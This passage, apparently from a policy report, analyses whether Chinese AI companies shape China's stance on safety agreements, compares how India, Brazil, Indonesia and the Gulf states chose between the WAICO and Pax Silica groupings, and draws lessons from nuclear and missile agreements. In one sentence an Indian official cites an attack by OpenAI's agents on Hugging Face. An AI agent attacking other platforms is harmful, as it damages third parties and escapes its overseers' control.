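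The state did not simply defeat industry in this case, because keeping Nvidia out helped Chinese chip makers, which supplied more than 41 percent of the AI processors shipped in China in 2025. Beijing may have favoured one industry over another, or it may have favoured chip makers because it wanted self-sufficiency anyway. Officials also seem to have eventually relaxed the policy, without giving it up, because AI developers were short of computing power.

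### What the companies want

There is less evidence on whether Chinese developers oppose safety rules at all. Their best-known complaint was about a requirement in the 2023 draft to produce accurate content. A company can object to being held responsible for every mistake a chatbot makes and still support testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the Beijing start-up Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The organisers had approached others, but Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, cautions that they didn't necessarily lack interest. Two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025.

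In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic version of the Seoul commitments, with some identical wording. Most of the country's leading developers had now made some kind of safety promise. The signatories agreed to look for severe threats by attacking their own models, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to create internal structures responsible for security.

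| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | The British and South Korean governments | An industry alliance under the guidance of China's industry ministry |
| Chinese signatories | Zhipu at first, then 01.AI and MiniMax | 17 companies |
| Testing for severe threats | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds of unacceptable risk, and a plan for reaching them | Yes, the central promise | No |
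| Open-source models | No specific promise | Appropriate safety measures |
| Security of data and infrastructure | Less detailed | More detailed |

The missing thresholds matter most because they are the part that could require a company to hold back a product. Their omission could easily reflect the state's wishes rather than pressure from companies. Singer suggests that the government left them out because it was trying to revive the economy and did not want to look as if it was overregulating AI after its earlier crackdown.

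The signatures are also ambiguous evidence of what the companies want, because a ministry backed the Chinese commitments and a company may have signed to please officials. Singer and Sheehan also think that Chinese developers, who used to have fairly wide freedom to set their own safety policies, may now hesitate to depart from what they believe the Party wants. If so, a developer worried about catastrophic risks might keep quiet until the leadership had spoken, and one that disliked safety rules might sign them anyway. The foreign ministry's angry reaction to the American calls for a slowdown in September 2026 is no better evidence of what Chinese developers want.

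Chinese AI firms' clearest commercial interest is in open models. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. The Fudan account argues that foreign programmers increasingly build on these models because they are good and cost little or nothing, and that Chinese software tools and cloud services may spread along with them. Chinese officials benefit too, because provinces can adapt an open model for hospitals or factories for much less than it would cost to train their own.

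An agreement that required developers to withdraw a dangerous model after its release would be almost impossible to reconcile with the business of releasing open models, since nobody can recall the copies. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to oppose it, but so would the government. If China rejected limits on open models, outsiders would find it very hard to tell whose objection was decisive.

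### Who speaks for China abroad

China's foreign ministry represents the country in international talks on AI, but the Asia Society analysis finds that the ministry lacks the expertise, rank and budget to direct the agencies that control AI policy at home. This weakness affected the first official AI talks between China and the United States, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts, while the ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, and the talks stalled.

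The commerce ministry has more leverage through its export controls, though more powerful bodies can intervene. The most influential officials may rarely meet foreign negotiators. They include Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who helps run the Party commission that oversees the Cyberspace Administration of China, and Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier responsible for science and technology.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) speaks for China in discussions among experts and describes itself as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It debuted alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers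 Built Their Own AI Safety*, name no AI company among its members. When they wrote, the network seemed to have no staff or budget of its own and did not test models, although some of its members did.

The network's leading figures are much more worried about catastrophe than Chinese policy as a whole suggests. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". But Singer and colleagues think the government probably supports the network mainly because it wants a place in global discussions. The network's name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. Foreign officials who deal mainly with CnAISDA could overestimate what Beijing would accept.

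Companies take part in this network only indirectly. One of its members, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, leads the industry alliance behind the December 2024 commitments. Another, the China Center for Information Industry Development, coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest the center may be there to balance the safety specialists by representing industrial development.

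Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and CnAISDA's best-known public advocate, has also taken a position that suits the developers. At the Paris summit, she defended open-source models against the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who considers them dangerous as they become more powerful. She accepted that they might be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find. There is no sign that a company asked her to say this, and she may simply believe it.

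Some executives have more direct access to top leaders. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Xi and Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, and Li invited his comments on the government's annual work report. A short meeting with Xi could help a developer more than a seat in any association. Any comments Liang made about safety at these meetings aren't public.

Developers could become more important if the talks with Washington get into detail. According to the Asia Society analysis, most of the expertise in building and testing frontier models is inside the companies, and any agreement will probably need a way for them to contribute. Diplomats would need engineers' help to write a workable test for dangerous capabilities, though not to agree on a principle.

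### From influence at home to a veto abroad

Chinese companies have been able to change the wording, scope and strictness of domestic rules, especially when part of the government agreed with them. But Xi and a few senior colleagues would almost certainly decide on a treaty limiting frontier AI themselves, and they would be less likely to publish a draft for comment. Companies have fared worst over Ant's listing and the H200 purchases, the cases in which the top leadership cared most about the outcome.

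Chinese AI developers therefore probably cannot veto a treaty, but their interests could still keep China out of one. The leadership regards AI as a source of growth and national power, so it would see serious damage to DeepSeek or Alibaba as damage to the country. In the earlier worked example, the developers may have no ceiling of their own, but they could lower the government's ceiling without lobbying. Compensating them might then make Beijing more willing to sign, even if they had no power to block the treaty.

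This conclusion is more certain for AI developers than for chip makers, whose interests match Beijing's goal of self-sufficiency, or for arms makers, which have their own links to the army.

It could also be wrong, because most rule-making in China happens behind closed doors. Sheehan worked backwards from the published rules, tracing terms and requirements through earlier documents and talking to people who had advised on the drafts. This method can reveal that a text changed, and sometimes why, but not which proposals were dropped before anyone wrote them down. If officials never propose a rule because they know Tencent or Huawei would object, there is no draft to study. Researchers who look only at published drafts will see the small concessions companies win and may miss larger ones.

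The evidence on the H200 episode has similar gaps. Anonymous sources revealed the instructions to companies, and even in May it was unclear which American changes had prompted them. Nobody outside the government can say how hard the companies argued, or whether their arguments or the chip shortage caused the change in July.

The dialogue between China and the United States may provide better evidence. If the two governments discuss a specific proposal, such as joint tests of models before release, Chinese developers will have something definite to gain or lose. An early objection from them would be more informative than any pledge they have signed so far.

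## Why India, Brazil, Indonesia and the Gulf states chose differently

China has both powerful AI companies and a rivalry with the United States, but the mix differs in other rising powers. Brazil has active business lobbies but no great-power rival, while India has a long conflict with China but no AI developer near the frontier. These countries' responses can be compared because the United States and China each set up an international AI grouping and sought members between December 2025 and July 2026.

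### Two invitations

China's grouping was WAICO, a Shanghai-based organisation that promises to help developing countries with AI. The United States launched its own partnership, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to make supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure less dependent on China. Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration at the launch, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) from the American think tank ITIF.

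At a Pax Silica summit in Washington in June, 35 governments also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. WAICO has no known rules limiting AI either. A country's choice between Pax Silica and WAICO is therefore better evidence of who its friends and suppliers are than of how much safety regulation it would accept.

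Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan and Oman are among WAICO's founders, but India, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Turkey are not, according to the full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. The site is better known for cars, but its list has the same numbers of African and Asian members as the news reports, so it is probably right.

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have signed both the American statement and the WAICO agreement, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. If signing one had no bearing on signing the other, we would expect about five of the UN's 193 members to have signed both (35 × 29 / 193 ≈ 5.3). The smaller overlap suggests that countries sorted themselves into camps, though not necessarily because of the rivalry, since WAICO's training is more useful to poorer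 countries and Pax Silica is more useful to countries with chip factories.

The United States now wants to make the division explicit. In a draft letter described by Outlook India, the State Department warns the 35 signatories against joining "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations and tells them to "choose deliberately".

### India

The press mostly attributes India's absence from WAICO to foreign policy. Outlook Business mentions India's tensions with China and its efforts to build its own AI through the government's IndiaAI Mission. The Tamil newspaper Dinamalar (2026) reports that India stayed out because it already belonged to Pax Silica. An opinion piece in The Week, *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignments as reasons, and warns that India could lose influence over AI rules.

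Membership of Pax Silica can't be the whole explanation. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, so the two weren't formally incompatible at the time. India may have guessed that Washington would object, but it had not yet received a letter telling it to choose. Dinamalar also overstates India's isolation by claiming that every other BRICS member joined WAICO. The UAE, Egypt and Iran belong to BRICS but are not on the list of founders.

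Rivalry with China is a better explanation, although it hasn't kept India out of every organisation that China leads. India was a founding member of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed and hosts in Beijing. But India joined before a clash on the disputed border killed 20 Indian soldiers in June 2020. The bank also lends money that India wanted for roads and railways, whereas WAICO offers training and a forum for shaping AI standards. India itself wants to lead developing countries on AI.

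Pakistan's presence probably mattered less, because India has belonged to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body, with both Pakistan and China since 2017. Strategic autonomy, India's traditional policy of avoiding dependence on any great power, doesn't explain the choice very well either. A government trying to keep its distance from both sides would probably not have joined the American partnership five months before refusing the Chinese one.

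Indian companies had little direct reason to oppose WAICO, since none of its known terms would burden them. They had stronger reasons to support Pax Silica. When India joined in February 2026, the electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the pact would greatly benefit the country's electronics and semiconductor industry. He said India had ten chip plants built or under way (The Free Press Journal, *India Joining 'Pax Silica' Will Shape 21st Century Order*, 2026). India and the United States signed a separate statement on an AI partnership the same day (Joseph, *India joins Pax Silica Initiative at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Representatives of Indian industry joined the official delegation to the Pax Silica summit in June (Business Standard, *India, 34 others sign statement on AI opportunity at Pax Silica Summit*, 2026).

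Industry may therefore have pulled India towards Washington, because companies hoping for American chips or investment would not have wanted WAICO to put them at risk. The emphasis on geopolitics in newspaper stories about the decision doesn't rule this out, since such stories are a poor guide to what companies asked for in private. But this influence would differ from that of a blocking coalition, because the companies would have been protecting a benefit they expected from the United States rather than resisting a burden from WAICO.

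Indian firms also face few domestic AI rules that an international agreement might tighten. The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures and don't propose a new AI law. At the New Delhi summit three months later, leading Indian and foreign companies adopted the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. The Quint's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Alliance for AI and Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes these as a voluntary framework to promote inclusive and shared AI development. This approach suits India's IT services companies, which mostly adapt other developers' models for their customers and presumably want those models to stay cheap and available.

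Indian officials say they want safety rules. In October 2026, after the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, Sudeep Shrivastava, the chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, argued that the two countries shouldn't write the rules alone. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that he cited an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as a reason for proper regulation. His complaint about being left out fits the explanation based on unequal terms. But his government had signed a statement against strict regulation less than four months earlier, so it may care more about having a say in the rules than about making them strict. At the same event, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had yet to produce a single benchmark for AI safety.

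### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil offers better evidence of what companies do when a government proposes rules that would cost them money. Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced bill 2338/2023, which would ban AI systems with excessive risks. Operators of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help doctors diagnose patients, would have duties such as managing data transparently and preventing discrimination. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, after more than a year of disputes among ministries, companies and campaign groups.

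The opposition included both Brazilian and foreign businesses, among them the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta, according to the news site Brasil de Fato. The site attributes a failed vote in the Senate committee to lobbying by CNI and technology companies and to resistance from right-wing parties. Most technology companies worked through associations, law firms and lobbying groups instead of speaking in their own names, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024).

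One of these associations, ABES, which represents software companies, called the text stricter than the EU's AI Act and blamed European regulation for driving away start-ups. It wanted the law to cover only the riskier systems (ABES, 2024). The coalition against the bill's copyright rules was broader. Brasscom's *Nota Multissetorial* (2024) carries the names of associations for start-ups and data centres, the American Chamber of Commerce, and producers of seeds, rubber and garlic. Some of these groups probably didn't have strong views on how to train a language model, so the list may mostly show how well Brazilian business groups support one another.

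The companies won some of these fights and lost others:

| What companies wanted | Main supporters | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the algorithms that recommend and distribute online content from the high-risk category | Large platforms | Accepted |
| Weaken or qualify the principle of "information integrity" | Large platforms and opposition senators | Partly accepted, with added references to freedom of expression |
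| Stop regulators from adding new systems to the high-risk list | CNI and technology companies | Rejected |
| Apply the law only to riskier systems | ABES and CNI | Rejected |
| Train models on online content without paying for it | Technology companies | Rejected |

Foreign platforms won the clearest concession, while CNI, the main group representing Brazilian industry, lost on its main demands. This outcome fits poorly with a theory about domestic industry, unless "domestic" includes the local lobbying of American companies. Opposition senators also sided with the platforms because they feared that the bill would lead to censorship of social media. The Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, described the change on algorithms as a deal between the parties to get the bill to a vote, according to Gazeta's *Senado aprova regras para uso da inteligência artificial*. As with China's chatbot rules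 in 2023, the companies asked for something that powerful people already had reason to want.

Campaigners who supported the bill saw industry as the main threat to it. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do PL 2338* (2024) accuses both traditional industry and the big platforms of trying to dilute it, and regrets that the text had already lost some protection for workers. The government was divided. President Lula officially supported letting regulators add new systems to the list as technology changed, but the development ministry wanted more legal certainty for investors and received CNI's proposals.

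The lobbying's effect is hard to establish. Sources in the Senate told Núcleo, a Brazilian news outlet, that everyone knew technology companies were drafting amendments for senators. When Núcleo asked who had attended the committee's final meetings, the Senate refused to identify visitors, citing data protection law.

The bill then stalled in the lower house. In slides presented to the Câmara dos Deputados in August 2025, CNI still objected to the bill's scope and its vague definition of high risk, and warned that the bill could make Brazilian AI unviable and the country more dependent on foreign technology. In June 2026, the chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote until the two houses could agree (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*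 (2026) reported a further delay until after the October elections.

On 5 November, the committee was still waiting for its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, to file an opinion, and no vote was scheduled. Any change would send the bill back to the Senate, according to the Rio Times' *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), which the newspaper's automated system compiled from the chamber's records. The copyright rules would require developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used and pay the owners. Foreign owners would qualify only if their countries gave Brazilians equivalent protection.

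The companies gain from each delay, but they may not have caused it. Deputies disagree about parts of the Senate's text, and Diário do Nordeste's *Projetos sobre IA ganham força no Congresso* reports that Ribeiro wants a compromise that wouldn't have to return to the Senate. A separate bill on competition in digital markets was also stuck in December. Opposition parties and parts of the political centre thought it gave the antitrust agency too much power, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Câmara tenta votar regulação econômica das big techs nesta quinta-feira (3)*. Technology laws seem to move slowly in Brazil even when the chamber's president pushes for a vote, as Motta did for that bill.

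The bill also only partly covers the dangers that international safety talks address. Most of the debate about it has been over copyright, social media and discrimination, and a company that fights those rules might still accept tests for dangerous capabilities. Ribeiro takes such dangers seriously. In November he said that leaders of large AI companies were worried about losing control of the technology, according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026).

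### From the bill to WAICO

Brazil signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, while its AI bill was stuck in Congress. *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (Silva, 2026) calls the decision a hedge against depending on either China or the United States. This is plausible because China is Brazil's largest trading partner, the two countries have no territorial dispute, and WAICO requires very little of its members.

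The businesses that fought the bill had no obvious reason to fight WAICO, which would not make them pay for training data or register their systems. If American platforms had as much influence over Brazil's foreign policy as they had over the Senate's list of high-risk systems, they might have steered the country towards Pax Silica, which Argentina and Chile joined in June, but Brazil moved towards WAICO instead. The platforms may have objected and lost, or they may not have cared.

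Business groups could still get another chance in Brazil's Congress, which normally has to approve a treaty before the government can ratify it. They found allies there on the AI bill, and a future agreement with real costs for companies would probably meet more resistance in Congress than in the foreign ministry. The executive could sign the agreement in good faith and then fail to get it approved, which is what Putnam called involuntary defection.

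### Indonesia and its neighbours

Southeast Asian countries split over the same invitation from Beijing. Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar became founders, while Singapore, Vietnam, Thailand, Timor-Leste and the Philippines stayed out. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes the split more to development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partnerships than to a clear choice between Washington and Beijing.

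Rivalry with China explains some of the pattern. The Philippines has a bitter dispute with China in the South China Sea and belongs to Pax Silica. But Malaysia and Indonesia both joined WAICO, even though Malaysia has competing claims in the same waters and Indonesia has repeatedly confronted Chinese vessels near its Natuna Islands. Singapore has no territorial dispute with China but stayed out of WAICO, perhaps because it was a founding member of Pax Silica and has a large chip industry.

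Indonesian companies mostly use AI that others have built, so WAICO could help them if it led to compatible standards and wider access to technology. The industry explanation therefore predicts that Indonesia would join, as does the explanation based on better terms. Indonesia has also signed most of the summit texts, and seems willing to join almost any initiative that requires little of it, whoever organises it.

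South Africa's decision resembles Brazil's, since it has no serious conflict with China and would benefit from the help. Pakistan had another reason to join, because China is its main arms supplier and its closest partner against India.

### Chips for the Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have plenty of money and energy for data centres but don't make advanced chips, so their AI companies depend on American export licences. The most important of these companies have close ties to their governments. The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain.

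To keep its American partners, G42 said in late 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company the following year. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

G42 then offered to build the monitoring itself. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the company announced an assurance framework for Pax Silica's compliance demands in February 2026. At the June summit, the UAE proposed a platform based on G42's technology that would show where advanced American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. The platform would use cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits. Its backers present it as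 a possible model for other countries, according to MENA Startup Digest's *UAE, Qatar, and Bahrain Sign Key US-Led Pact*.

This goes further in substance than any of the summit declarations. Inspectors enforcing a treaty that capped computing power would need much the same information about chips, and critics of such treaties doubt that anyone would grant them that much access. The UAE offered such access voluntarily in exchange for something its companies badly wanted. China faced a comparable choice over Nvidia's H200, which also came with American conditions, and held back most of the purchases. Unlike the UAE, China has its own chip makers to protect and sees the United States as a rival.

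However, Washington wants this monitoring in order to keep its chips away from China and other unauthorised users, and a licensed customer could use them to train a dangerous model without breaking that rule. The June statement also committed the UAE to "pro-innovation" regulation. The Gulf deals therefore suggest that a friendly state may accept intrusive monitoring in return for chips, but not that it would accept limits on what its companies build.

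We can't tell whether G42 or the UAE government led the country to accept America's rules. G42 gets chips and might gain customers for its tracking system, and the UAE Embassy in Washington lists the company, its subsidiary Core42 and the investment company MGX in the delegation to the June summit. But the government wanted to make the country a centre for AI anyway, and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* presents the agreement as part of that national plan.

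Oman is a useful comparison because it joined WAICO. It has no AI company on the scale of G42 and much less to lose if Washington restricts its access to chips, so industry interests could explain its choice. But Oman also has a long tradition of staying on good terms with rival powers, which would explain the choice equally well.

### Comparing the countries

The table's descriptions of industry and rivalry are rough judgements, and the last column gives the explanation that fits best, though no one has proved it.

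| Country | AI industry | Main rival | Choice in 2026 | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Large IT services sector, growing chip industry, no frontier developer | China, then Pakistan | Pax Silica, not WAICO | Rivalry with China, reinforced by hopes for the chip industry |
| Brazil | Mostly adapts foreign models, but has strong business lobbies | None comparable | WAICO, not Pax Silica | Cheap access to help, and a hedge between the powers |
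| Indonesia | Mostly uses foreign models | None comparable | WAICO, not Pax Silica | Development needs |
| South Africa | Mostly uses foreign models | None comparable | WAICO, not Pax Silica | Probably development needs |
| Pakistan | Small | India | WAICO, not Pax Silica | Partnership with China |
| UAE | Large state-linked companies that depend on American chips | Iran, though not in AI | Pax Silica, not WAICO | Access to chips |
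| Saudi Arabia | New state-owned company that depends on American chips | Iran, though not in AI | Not WAICO | Probably access to chips |

India and Brazil are the most informative pair to compare. Both are large democracies whose companies mostly build on foreign models, and both want rich countries to share the benefits of AI. The biggest relevant difference is India's conflict with China, and only India refused China's invitation. But India also has closer commercial ties to the American technology industry, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of rivalry. With seven countries and four explanations, almost any pair will differ in more than one relevant way.

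Most of the evidence for these motives also comes from public statements or journalists' interpretations of them. A government that stayed out of WAICO to protect a chip deal might publicly cite its values instead, and one that joined to please Beijing might cite development.

The industry explanation also implies that India should be more open to strict rules than China. India's signature on the June statement, which puts growth before strict regulation, is some evidence against this. However, India may have signed mainly for the chips and investment, and it gave up nothing by signing.

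## What weapons agreements show, from nuclear arms to autonomous weapons

India and Brazil gave up very little by choosing between Pax Silica and WAICO. Countries can give up much more in weapons agreements, which take sales away from arms exporters, end the projects of state laboratories and let foreign inspectors into factories. Rivalry should also influence decisions about weapons more than any others, so these agreements are a hard test for the industry explanation. If companies and laboratories affect what governments do about nuclear arms and missiles, they could easily affect an AI agreement, which would also restrict a large civilian business.

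### Nuclear weapons and open economies

Solingen (1994) argues in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* that fear of a rival doesn't fully explain which countries have wanted nuclear weapons. Countries such as South Korea and Taiwan had faced much the same threats for 30 years, but their nuclear policies had changed. Argentina and Brazil were in a far safer region than the Middle East, yet they kept open the option of building nuclear weapons for over two decades.

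Solingen argues that whether a state seeks nuclear weapons depends on who governs it. Exporters, large banks and firms with foreign partners need access to markets, loans and technology, and since the 1970s a suspicious nuclear programme has put that access at risk. These groups also tend to want a smaller state, while nuclear programmes support large state agencies. Firms that need protection from imports, state employees and nationalist or religious movements have less to lose abroad, and their leaders can use a bomb as a symbol of independence.

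Solingen's sharpest contrast is between the two Koreas. South Korea's leaders considered building a bomb in 1971, when foreign markets and loans were helping the economy grow by about 10 percent a year. After the United States threatened a major break in economic relations, they cancelled the programme and ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1975. North Korea built its politics around self-reliance. It ratified the treaty in 1985, after a feeble attempt at economic reform, but resisted full inspections and announced in March 1993 that it would withdraw. By then foreign governments had not delivered the economic ties they had promised, and she thinks this helped the hardliners defeat the few reformers.

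Argentina and Brazil took longer. Their military governments began to cooperate on nuclear matters in 1980, but the programmes shrank mainly when later governments cut state spending. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Democracy alone can't explain this cooperation, because it began under dictatorships.

In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Solingen extended the argument to nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East. Most East Asian leaders relied on trade and growth to stay in power, while Middle Eastern leaders relied more on protected markets and nationalism. In *Author's Response*, a reply to the book's reviewers, she uses Taiwan to show why domestic politics matters even under heavy foreign pressure. Taiwan feared a Chinese invasion and doubted American protection, but it gave in to American demands much more readily than other countries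 did. She argues that this was because its leaders needed export markets and foreign capital more than a bomb.

In Solingen's account, companies often help an agreement instead of blocking it, but only if staying out would lose them business. No country today loses market access for refusing limits on frontier AI. Solingen also restricts her theory to second-tier powers and names China as an exception, because it joined the world economy while resisting other international rules. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting what India, Brazil or the UAE would do than what China would do.

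### The realist replies

Events in 1998 damaged part of the argument. Solingen had presented Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's prime minister in the early 1990s, as a free-market politician who rose to power shortly before Pakistan proposed a nuclear-free zone in South Asia. But in May 1998, during his second term, Sharif ordered nuclear tests about two weeks after India's. Both governments expected sanctions, and India's economy had been opening to the world since 1991. The theory could still explain India's tests, because a nationalist party had just taken power there, but it doesn't help much with Sharif's decision, which is easy to explain as a response to India.

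Debs and Monteiro argue in *Nuclear Politics* (2016) that security concerns drive the spread of nuclear weapons. A state must be both willing and able to build them. In their article *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, they define a willing state as one that faces a grave threat against which no ally offers reliable protection. On this view, South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes because they depended on American protection. Gerzhoy suggests in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that American security guarantees may not have been enough to stop West Germany between 1954 and 1969, and that Washington may also have needed to threaten to abandon it.

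Brazil's restraint fits realism too. Debs and Monteiro quote Maximiano da Fonseca, navy minister from 1979 to 1984, who said that building a bomb in Brazil "would be stupid" because the country faced no threats. But in those years his navy was secretly developing uranium enrichment, officially to fuel submarines. A lack of enemies may explain why Brazil never built a bomb, but not why part of the state spent so much on technology that could have produced one.

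Solingen answers the realists that protection and pressure work only on governments that are receptive to them. Superpower commitments didn't stop North Korea, Pakistan or Iraq from seeking nuclear weapons, while Egypt, Libya, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear ambitions without them. She accepts that the balance of power matters more than domestic politics in some cases, and that her East Asian examples are easy cases for a theory about alliances. The South Korean case can't settle the dispute, because Park Chung-hee's government depended on the United States for both trade and defence.

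Another difficulty is that researchers can almost always find some domestic cause after the event. *The Domestic Politics of Nuclear Choices* warns that unless they are connected, such findings could become a "laundry list" that explains little of the variation between countries.

Realism better explains how the first nuclear agreements between the superpowers came about. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of dangerous nuclear work, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could badly hurt the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.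 Commercial interests aren't needed to explain either outcome.

### India's strategic enclave

Solingen's coalitions include large parts of society, but a few thousand well-placed state employees can also have great influence. In *India's "Strategic Enclave"* (1992), the political scientist Itty Abraham used that term for the state laboratories and factories that develop India's nuclear, space and missile technology. The enclave is separate from the older factories that make ordinary weapons for the army. Civilian scientists run most of it, and secrecy protects much of its work from parliament and the press. It doesn't need to make a profit, but the people who work there have budgets, careers and prestige to defend.

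Their leaders also know more than the politicians who are supposed to control them. In October 1964, eight days after China's first nuclear test, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy programme, said on the radio that 50 atomic bombs would cost less than 100 million rupees, about $21 million at the time. His estimate was far too low because it left out most of the cost of the facilities needed to make them. China's test had given India a security reason to consider nuclear weapons, and Bhabha's estimate made them seem affordable. When Indira Gandhi approved India's first test, held in 1974, she relied on a small group of scientists and advisers and hardly involved the armed forces.

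The scientists later influenced an international agreement directly. In 2005, the United States offered India civilian nuclear trade if it separated its civilian reactors from its military ones and opened the civilian ones to international inspection. In February 2006, while negotiations continued, Anil Kakodkar, the head of India's atomic energy department, publicly objected to inspections of the country's fast breeder reactors, which produce plutonium. India's plan, announced the following month, put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and left the breeders out. The deal took effect in 2008.

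Kakodkar, a serving official, argued in public against something a foreign government wanted while his own government was still deciding. This is better evidence of independent influence than most of what we have on Chinese AI companies. However, the scientists narrowed the agreement without preventing it. They also had a security argument, because plutonium from breeders can be used in weapons, and the government may have wanted to keep that option anyway.

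### China's missile exporters

In the 1980s, China's leaders cut military spending and told the arms industry to earn more of its own money. *Beijing's Defense Establishment* (1991), by John Lewis, Hua Di and Xue Litai, describes how China's arms export corporations responded. Some belonged to the ministries that made weapons, while one of the most successful, Poly Technologies, belonged to the army's General Staff. The corporations competed for foreign customers and had close connections to senior leaders, in some cases through family. The foreign ministry had to deal with American complaints about the sales, but it lacked the rank to overrule the corporations.

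The most controversial sales included anti-ship missiles to Iran and, in a deal that became public in 1988, ballistic missiles to Saudi Arabia with a range of over 2,500 kilometres. These companies had informal power because the leadership had to consult the institutions that owned them. AI developers in China today don't seem to have that kind of power.

But overruling diplomats is easier than overruling the leadership, and the biggest sales also served national goals. The Saudi deal brought Beijing closer to a government that still recognised Taiwan, and Saudi Arabia switched its recognition to China in 1990. Missile technology for Pakistan strengthened China's closest partner in South Asia against India. The exporters' influence is easier to see in smaller sales that earned money but offered little strategic benefit.

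China's conduct did change, though slowly and unevenly:

| Date | Pressure or reward from Washington | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Sanctions on two Chinese companies over missile technology for Pakistan, lifted after China's promise | A promise to follow the main international guidelines on missile exports |
| 1993–94 | New sanctions, also lifted after a promise | A ban on exporting ground-to-ground missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km |
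| 2000 | An offer to resume licences for launching American satellites on Chinese rockets | A promise not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons |
| 2002 | Continued pressure, including sanctions in 2001 | Published rules and a control list for missile exports |

Evan Medeiros, in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), credits American diplomacy with a significant part of this change, along with Beijing's gradual recognition that the spread of such weapons could harm China too. The 2000 offer is a good example of a side payment aimed at the right group. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, one of the two companies sanctioned in 1991, also sold satellite launches, so Washington was offering new business to a company that the export limits would hurt.

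Other conditions changed along with compensation. In *Chinese Arms Exports*, Gill and Medeiros (2000) note that China's arms sales had already fallen significantly in the 1990s after a boom in the 1980s. The end of the Iran-Iraq War in 1988 had deprived the exporters of eager customers, so they had less to lose from restraint. In 1998, China's leadership ordered the army to give up most of its businesses, which weakened some of the exporters' protectors.

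The restraint was also incomplete. Kenneth Juster, a US commerce official, complained in 2003 that Chinese companies were still exporting sensitive goods and that Beijing was reluctant to let American officials check where controlled American goods had gone. Even so, China accepted limits that cost its exporters money while it remained wary of the United States, which had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Rivalry didn't prevent an agreement, probably because the limits applied to China's exports and not to its own missiles.

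### Two treaties that treated inspection differently

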